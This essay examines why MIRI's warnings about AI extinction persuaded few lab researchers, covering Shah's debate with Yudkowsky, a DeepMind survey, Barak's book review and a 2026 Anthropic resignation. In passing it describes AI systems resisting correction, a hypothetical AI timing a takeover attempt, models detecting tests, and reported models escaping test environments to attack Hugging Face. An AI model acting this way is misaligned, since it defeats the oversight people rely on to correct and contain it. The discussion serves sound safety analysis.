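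Shah agreed to change the wording, but he wanted to know whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's outlook a great deal, or hardly at all because he had several other independent reasons to expect doom. When the summary came out that January, the Alignment Newsletter (2022) called the argument "His argument in this dialogue". This is accurate, but a researcher with limited time can't tell from it whether to start with that argument.

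They also disagreed about who was being vague. Yudkowsky thought optimists relied on abstract phrases such as "AI that helps with alignment research". In his view, they imagined a powerful AI when asked whether it would be useful and a weak one when asked whether it would be safe. He believed their optimism would disappear if they described one particular system.

Shah said he had the same trouble with stories about doom. He then gave three concrete examples: an AI could label the parts of a neural network with readable names, rewrite the network as code that people can follow, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky, who had thought of similar things, replied that better tools for seeing inside an AI would give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that they still disagreed after he had been concrete,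 so vagueness wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Yudkowsky in turn described a successor to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, that learns from video games, text and robots until it begins to manipulate people. Shah could see how this might end in catastrophe, but a later step in the argument did not convince him. In that step, people train an AI to behave well while it is too weak to do harm, and it then becomes powerful enough to act in situations unlike any it trained on. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over and its willingness to accept correction to fail. Shah saw no great reason to expect either success or failure, and wrote that he was "not clear on why you expect this so strongly". Yudkowsky asked whether Shah had read the explanation in the debate with Ngo, which he had.

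### Eight raters at DeepMind

DeepMind researchers gave the List of Lethalities the most systematic answer it got from any lab. On 12 August 2022 Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of the alignment team anonymously rated its 43 items on a scale from agree to disagree. All eight had read the original, though some rated short summaries instead. These are the items Krakovna listed as drawing the most agreement and the most disagreement:

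| Item | Claim | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI won't stop at human ability or human learning speed | Agreed |
| 2 | A capable enough unaligned AI could easily take over | Agreed |
| 8 | Abilities learned for wanted tasks carry over to unwanted ones | Agreed |
| 14 | Some problems may appear only once the situation is dangerous | Agreed |
| 16 | Training an AI on an exact goal doesn't make it want that goal | Agreed |
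| 18 | No reliable signal shows whether an AI's output is aligned | Agreed |
| 23 | Accepting correction goes against the grain of pursuing outcomes | Agreed |
| 28 | A powerful AI will find options that people can't foresee | Agreed |
| 36 | Human weaknesses make a strong AI hard to contain | Agreed |
| 6 | Someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops all others from building a deadly one | Disagreed |
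| 24 | People confuse two routes to alignment, and both are unsolvable for different reasons | Disagreed |
| 39 | Nobody knows how to train people to notice lethal problems unaided | Disagreed |
| 42 | A world that was going to survive would have a plan by now | Disagreed |

The team was divided on another sixteen items, including the claims that the world can't just decide not to build AGI and that no weak system could end the danger.

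The eight had clearly not ignored MIRI, and they accepted more of its technical case than the complaint about the labs would suggest. But they often agreed with a claim and rejected the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. Krakovna thought she should have asked for two ratings, one for the claim and one for how much it added to the risk. Two ratings would have helped with item 23, for example. Raters mostly agreed that an AI intent on achieving outcomes will resist correction, but one thought people could avoid building AIs that are so single-minded, and another doubted that every AI tends that way.

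One rater objected strongly to item 6 because it makes a tiny group responsible for saving the world. This rater expected most people to oppose building such a dangerous AI, and a tiny group to want to build it anyway. The rater thought an AGI would do more good by helping people understand the risk or write better regulations. When MIRI turned to governments and the public the next year, it came closer to this rater's position than to Yudkowsky's item 6.

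None of the comments mentions contempt, although the List contains a lot of it. Several describe an item as misleading. One criticism is that Yudkowsky wrote as if training against an interpretability tool would definitely produce a deceptive AI, when it might produce an aligned one. Another is that he understated how drastically the debate would change if researchers caught an existing AI planning to kill people. A third is that the List wasn't particularly useful, except to the extent that it shocked people into action. These are mostly objections to overstatement, and they concern particular claims that Yudkowsky could have defended or withdrawn.

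Krakovna's post also listed what the arguments might imply for the team's own work:

- helping people cooperate to avoid unaligned AI, for example through controls on computing power
- limiting how far an AI pursues outcomes of its own
- monitoring AI systems' abilities more closely
- testing whether AI systems learn to evade interpretability tools
- expanding the team's work on interpretability and on feedback that judges an AI's reasoning as well as its results

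Looking back later, she wrote that the team was working on "basically all of these things".

This is the best evidence that MIRI's arguments changed work at a lab, but it is fairly weak. The team was already doing the work in the last item and only meant to expand it. It might have taken up the others because AI was improving quickly, and Krakovna doesn't say which projects would not have existed without the List. She also hoped other groups would repeat the survey. A few people asked for the template, but apparently none used it, so we have nothing comparable from OpenAI or Anthropic.

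The team kept publishing on the same questions. Krakovna collected its posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). In one, Ramana Kumar asked whether an AI's capabilities would generalise further than its alignment, the step at which Shah had stopped following Yudkowsky's argument.

### An invitation to publish plans

In December 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge from Yudkowsky and Soares to the labs. OpenAI had published an outline of its approach to alignment, which was to use AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI for publishing it, and they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, though the companies could leave out anything sensitive. They argued that writing a plan forces a company to put its main assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky's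 impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

A reader asked why MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft first, which would have been more polite and perhaps more effective. Bensinger answered that many critics would never write about an organisation if they had to consult it first. He offered to publicise any reply and said people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was, and someone from MIRI replied that it currently had no organisational plan for solving alignment.

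OpenAI responded quickly. Jan Leike, who led alignment work there, thanked people for their criticisms, asked for more, and linked to a longer defence of the approach, though he didn't expect it to persuade most of them. DeepMind's response was less direct. On 7 March 2023 Krakovna posted slides from a talk on the alignment team's strategy, which compared the team's thinking with both OpenAI's plan and the List of Lethalities. The team was less confident than OpenAI that its training methods would work by default, so it relied more on interpretability and on tests for dangerous abilities. A reader welcomed the slides and said that other labs, including Anthropic, still needed to publish a plan.

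Krakovna had prepared the talk for a training programme, so the invitation may not have prompted her to post it. Three weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that DeepMind had no plan. Given the slides, this was unfair as a description of the alignment team. It was easier to defend as a description of the company, because DeepMind had not officially endorsed the slides and Krakovna called them a work in progress. Yudkowsky may have thought that such an outline didn't deserve to be called a plan, but he gave TIME's readers no hint that it existed.

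### Barak, Shah and the 2025 book

Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the 2025 book's bluntness in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, even though the book calls for a ban on his employer's main project. He liked that Yudkowsky and Soares were honest about their fears and the policies they wanted, rather than pushing for regulation under another pretext. He enjoyed the book and found the writing clear, although some of the parables made no sense to him.

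Barak objected that the book's view of AI is too "binary". Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between machines that people craft and AI systems that people grow without understanding them. Barak replied that nobody fully understands the tens of millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows either, and that companies shape their AI systems well enough for hundreds of millions of people to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares also separate the time before an AI can kill everyone from the time after. Barak expects abilities to grow continuously, so that people can learn from a long series of failures. He called the book's view "anti empirical" because any success with today's systems would count only as evidence from the time before an AI can kill everyone.

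Someone, evidently Yudkowsky since Barak's response mentions "your book", replied that even with smooth progress, people's methods must still work the first time a failure could kill everyone. He added that some audiences always seem to hear this as a claim about sudden jumps in ability.

Another commenter gave an example of how gradual progress could end in a sudden attack. Suppose an AI's chance of successfully seizing power rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the chance reaches 23 percent. Its makers would see 22 days of good behaviour and then an all-out attempt. Barak answered that this assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. He said that if there were many copies from several companies, some would probably misbehave or get caught much earlier. He thought that if humanity failed, it would have had "many shots" and missed them all.

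Barak conceded in this exchange that current alignment methods won't scale and that researchers need new ones. He also agreed that if AI systems throughout the economy all turned malicious at once, they might be able to cause human extinction. When he asked what evidence from present systems would change his critics' expectations, one of them named two things that people can check: almost no failures on today's safety tests, and a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards.

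People who have studied the question for years still disagree about how gradual AI progress will be. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, someone who had just talked to Christiano, a leading advocate of the gradual view, said Christiano now gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff, by his own definition. If this second-hand report is right, the disagreement between Barak and MIRI is harder to settle than either side suggests.

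Some reviewers outside the labs liked the book's manner less than Barak did. Clara Collier, in Asterisk, complained about examples that don't quite work and premises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain. Transformer's reviewer thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Both objected to the quality of the explanation rather than to contempt or excessive certainty. Collier's more serious criticism was that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to revise their views as AI changed.

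Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained his position to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in an interview recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough that he has built his career on preventing it, but he knows of no "particularly compelling argument" that it would happen by default. Companies train AI on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. An AI that learns to cheat on them will probably learn to grab rewards within that time, and Shah sees no strong reason to expect it to develop the long-term ambitions that would make it seek power. Most reported cases of scheming don't look to him like a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own.

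However, he takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current systems. He agrees with MIRI that safety methods will have to keep working as AI becomes able to take over, and that an AI might behave well until then. He is more optimistic than MIRI because he thinks researchers can study many of the underlying problems beforehand.

Shah declined to go through Yudkowsky's argument in the interview. He called it a very deep worldview and said he feels that whenever he disputes one part, he will hear that Yudkowsky really meant something else. He had engaged with the argument a fair amount and accepted that it makes misaligned goals plausible, but he didn't see how Yudkowsky got from plausible to extremely likely. He had said nearly the same thing in 2021.

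Neither Barak nor Shah objects to being insulted or frightened. Shah comes closer to complaining about style, but his difficulty is working out exactly what the argument is. For example, he asked Yudkowsky how much depended on the argument Yudkowsky had given Ngo.

### Why so little changed

DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety and ask what had changed their minds. Shah told Wiblin that, with perhaps one exception, they named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. If so, arguments from MIRI or anyone else did little to change their minds, regardless of tone.

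When Wiblin asked Shah which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah chose Redwood Research's work on AI control, meaning ways to use an AI safely even if it might be misaligned. He especially valued its distinction between trusted models, which are probably too weak to scheme, and untrusted ones. He advises outsiders who want a lab to change its work to think of the companies as apathetic, not hostile. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves one can damage others. Outsiders should therefore say exactly what the company needs to do and why it won't hurt anything else, but MIRI rarely offered the labs anything so specific.

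Disagreement about substance explains most of what these researchers wrote. If it is the main obstacle, careful readers of MIRI should keep objecting to the same few steps in its argument, even when nobody has offended them. Shah objected to the same step in 2021 and 2025. The DeepMind raters accepted many of the premises but questioned the conclusions drawn from them, and Barak praised the book but rejected its picture of a single dangerous threshold.

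Pay and career might partly explain why they found those steps unconvincing, since people with good jobs at a lab have reasons to believe those jobs are worth doing. But this is probably not the main explanation. If it were, equally well-informed people without such jobs should mostly agree with MIRI. Christiano and MacAskill had no such jobs when they criticised MIRI, and both reject near-certain doom. The anonymous DeepMind raters were also, if anything, more open than Yudkowsky to the idea that the world might cooperate to avoid building AGI, which would be surprising if they were mainly protecting their salaries.

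Careers could still matter if researchers who agree with MIRI are less likely to take lab jobs. Suppose 30 of 100 young safety researchers agree with MIRI and 70 don't. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second join labs, the labs get 3 people who agree and 35 who don't. Only about 8 percent of their safety staff would then share MIRI's view, even though nobody had changed their mind for money. To separate this from an effect of the job itself, someone would have to ask the same researchers for their estimates before they joined a lab, while they worked there and after they left.

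Lab researchers have had fewer long exchanges with MIRI since 2023, possibly because MIRI has chosen to address other audiences. But that choice can't explain why its earlier arguments failed to persuade Ngo, Shah and the DeepMind raters, since those arguments were meant for people like them.

If contempt were the main obstacle, we would expect lab researchers to have complained about it, broken off discussions after insults, or agreed more readily when someone made the case politely. Turner and Hadfield-Menell describe something like this, but Ngo, Shah, Barak and the DeepMind raters don't. As with the comment threads, we can learn little from this about people who never answered.

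Among the people who did answer, unclear explanation seems to have done more harm than rudeness. Ngo misjudged how hopeless Yudkowsky felt because of one word. Shah asked in 2021 how much depended on a particular argument, and four years later he still felt that the case shifted whenever he challenged it. If Yudkowsky had said which argument mattered most and what would make him give it up, Shah could have concentrated on that argument.

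## Does the same warning fare better from a different speaker?

In nearly all of these exchanges the warning came from Yudkowsky, Soares or someone close to them, so it is hard to tell whether researchers disliked the warning or the people giving it. If alarm itself puts researchers off, they should react just as badly when it comes from one of their own. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and raised the alarm in seven posts on X.

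### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reproduces most of his thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble".

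This is about as harsh on the companies as Yudkowsky's TIME article, but Coxon was much less certain about extinction. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", where MIRI says "will". He was reporting what developers believe, which they could confirm or deny, and did not argue that they are right. He sounded surer about what AI would be able to do, and expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" to arrive soon.

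Coxon didn't belittle safety researchers either. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the safety work at either company fake, a word Yudkowsky had used to dismiss most of the field's work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. A safety researcher at Anthropic could agree with all this and still think their own work was worth doing.

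The table compares Coxon's position with MIRI's and with those of two people at Anthropic who answered him.

| Speaker | Position | Stated danger | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Leaders of MIRI | Everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | A worldwide halt, perhaps for decades |
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Agreements between labs on pace, perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities |
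| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10 percent within a decade | None in his reply |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees | A slower pace, without halting training |

### The colleagues who agreed

Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track".

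Samuel Marks, the Anthropic team leader who may have been the graduate student with the private list of disagreements, also replied. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He was speaking for himself, and said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

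So an alarming tone alone doesn't stop lab safety researchers from replying, or from agreeing in public. But these three were describing what they already believed, and their replies don't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. Hubinger had worked at MIRI, so he is a poor example of a researcher who ignored the warning until a better messenger delivered it.

Hubinger's estimate is also hard to compare with MIRI's because, like Soares's figure for the next decade, it depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence in time. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade could reflect an 80 percent chance that superintelligence arrives and a 12.5 percent chance of extinction if it does, or a 12 percent chance that it arrives and an 83 percent chance of extinction if it does. Hubinger didn't say which was closer to his view, and "more than 10 percent" could mean much more.

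Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. But among machine-learning researchers at large in 2022, those with more experience saw less risk. Marks was giving an impression, not survey results, but if he is right, the most influential people at the labs are among those who least need persuading that the danger exists.

Coxon had said something similar about executives and senior researchers, but he also accused many of them of disguising their fear. He wrote that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people "express fear privately". MIRI had made the same complaint about its more diplomatic allies in 2024. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the fear, but in the statements quoted above neither confirmed that anyone had disguised it, and Amodei had given his own figure on a public stage. Coxon may still be right about emphasis,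 which was also Bensinger's complaint about Anthropic.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) borrows the term "preference cascade" for the agreement that followed Coxon's thread. The term describes people revealing an opinion they had hidden once they see that others share it. The graduate student of 2022 did the same when Christiano published his disagreements with Yudkowsky, although the hidden opinion in that case was disagreement with a warning. In both cases the person who spoke first was someone researchers could regard as a colleague.

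Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". In an essay published the day before, he had argued for pacing AI development but wrote that this did not mean halting training. As paddo observes, the two men agreed about the danger and drew different conclusions from it. A lab's chief executive can accept a well-placed speaker's alarming account of the danger and keep building AI, just as a researcher can accept most of MIRI's case and stay in the same job.

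Researchers who thought extinction very unlikely had no obvious reason to reconsider. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the big labs, wrote in Interconnects that the probability of extinction was too low to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He considered Coxon sincere and defended him against personal attacks. He also credited Hubinger with being clear, because people often mean very different things by "existential risk", but he still rejected the claim. Lambert counted "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk, so he would probably still think MIRI's estimate far too high if it fell from 99 percent to Hubinger's 10.

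An insider's warning can also provoke a reaction that an outsider's wouldn't. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation, and he titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Nobody could describe MIRI's warning as a threat in quite this way, because MIRI isn't building what it warns about.

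### More than 150 million views

Coxon's first post had passed 150 million views by 10 September and passed 173 million later that month. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. His post drew about one million views.

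All three were insiders, and Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, was more senior than Coxon and closer to the subject. If being an insider were enough, Leike's warning should have fared at least as well as Coxon's. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, close to Hubinger's figure. Something other than the speaker's standing must explain much of the difference in how the warnings fared.

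One possible explanation is what AI systems had done that summer. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers in September 2026 could connect Coxon's warning to these recent events, while Hinton's listeners in 2023 had to imagine such events.

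Lichtenberg also points to anger about data centres. By the time Coxon posted, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov had both found that at least 71 percent of respondents opposed having one nearby. People who were already angry at AI companies may have welcomed an employee's accusation for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. Once the post was spreading, its popularity alone could have made it more convincing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it.

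Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert thinks this was ordinary media coordination and that nobody involved expected such a response.

Giving up his Anthropic equity probably made Coxon more believable. He left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, so it was hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value for his own gain. He still held equity in OpenAI. Soares has also made financial sacrifices for his beliefs, but he didn't give up shares in a company about to go public.

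We can learn almost nothing about researchers from the view count. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by Nolan's figure, had signed a letter that July asking for ways to slow AI development deliberately. If each of them had viewed Coxon's post ten times, they would have accounted for fewer than one in ten thousand of its views.

The letter also came before Coxon's resignation, as did a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down. Many lab employees had evidently moved towards supporting a slowdown after the models' escape, without Coxon's help. This agrees with what Shah reported about researchers at DeepMind. Coxon gave a similar account of himself. He told Axios that he quit because of the pressure to win and because models had become harder to monitor as they improved.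 For example, models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

### "What are we supposed to do about it?"

Journalists soon made a complaint about Coxon that MIRI has heard for years. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone should do. He named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing the companies were keeping secret.

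Forlini is right that the thread gave ordinary readers little to do, but it did discuss policy. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked lab researchers directly whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or "call for different conditions". That is closer to a request a lab employee can act on than MIRI's advice to talk to family and vote, though neither offers a research project.

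Hubinger and his colleagues responded to Coxon and agreed that Anthropic lacked an alignment plan, though he had not supplied one himself. Forlini suggested that Coxon's vagueness might have helped, because other researchers could speak up without having to prove anything. The missing agenda may matter more later, when someone who agrees has to decide what to do. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reported that Coxon was still calling for slower development in November, in a talk at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich.

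### The backlash

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been around for a long time, but they spiked just after Coxon resigned.

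Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston names the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this kind of work. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". But some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the fears as hype from AI companies.

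Johnston searched for accounts that pushed this message, so we can't use his collection to judge how much of the public's scepticism was sincere, and a tie to the industry doesn't prove that somebody paid for a post. Amodei's essay on pacing also appeared four days after Coxon's thread and probably drew some of the criticism. Still, the timing makes it hard to blame the backlash on MIRI's manners. Coxon hadn't insulted any researchers and had told Axios that the word doom was "kind of silly", but opponents responded to his concern by calling safety advocates doomers.

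Few of these attackers were the lab researchers whom MIRI supposedly alienated. Their campaign could affect researchers indirectly, by making it riskier to agree with any warning about extinction. Lambert feared that it would also hurt people like him, who worry about AI but not about extinction, because opponents of regulation could now dismiss all safety work as a doomer delusion.

### Someone other than Yudkowsky

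MIRI had been looking for other speakers well before Coxon resigned. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it was not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous and might invest heavily in "a spokesperson who is not Eliezer". It cited his limited time, energy and endurance, and did not mention his manner. Journalists had asked for more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give, but by the end of 2024 MIRI was calling spokesperson "an especially tough role to fill".

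In its December 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) still hoped to add spokespeople. It also planned to produce less new material and help others warn their own audiences, because its staff had the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they trust. MIRI wanted to hire someone to measure which messages work and someone to manage relationships with allies, among whom it counted the labs' safety teams. Its meetings with policymakers had already shifted from Yudkowsky to Soares, Bourgon and the governance researchers, who held most of them.

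There is little direct evidence of how many readers MIRI loses because of Yudkowsky's reputation. The admirer in the potted-plant exchange thought that people's opinions of him affected whether they would read the 2025 book, but that is one person's experience, and the admirer didn't say whether any of those people worked at a lab.

Coxon benefited from being unknown. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, he had never spoken publicly about his fears, and his first tweet announced his resignation. Critics searched his background anyway but found no failed forecasts or old insults, whereas Yudkowsky has given them both for more than twenty years. The experiments on confident witnesses suggest that such a record matters. A new MIRI spokesperson would also start with a clean record but would gradually lose it by making predictions.

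But a new spokesperson might not deliver Coxon's message. MIRI looks for communicators who are "aligned with MIRI's perspective", so they might be gentler than Yudkowsky but would still say that everyone will die. Hubinger and Marks agreed with a former colleague who said "could", and we can't tell from their replies how they would have answered if he had said "will".
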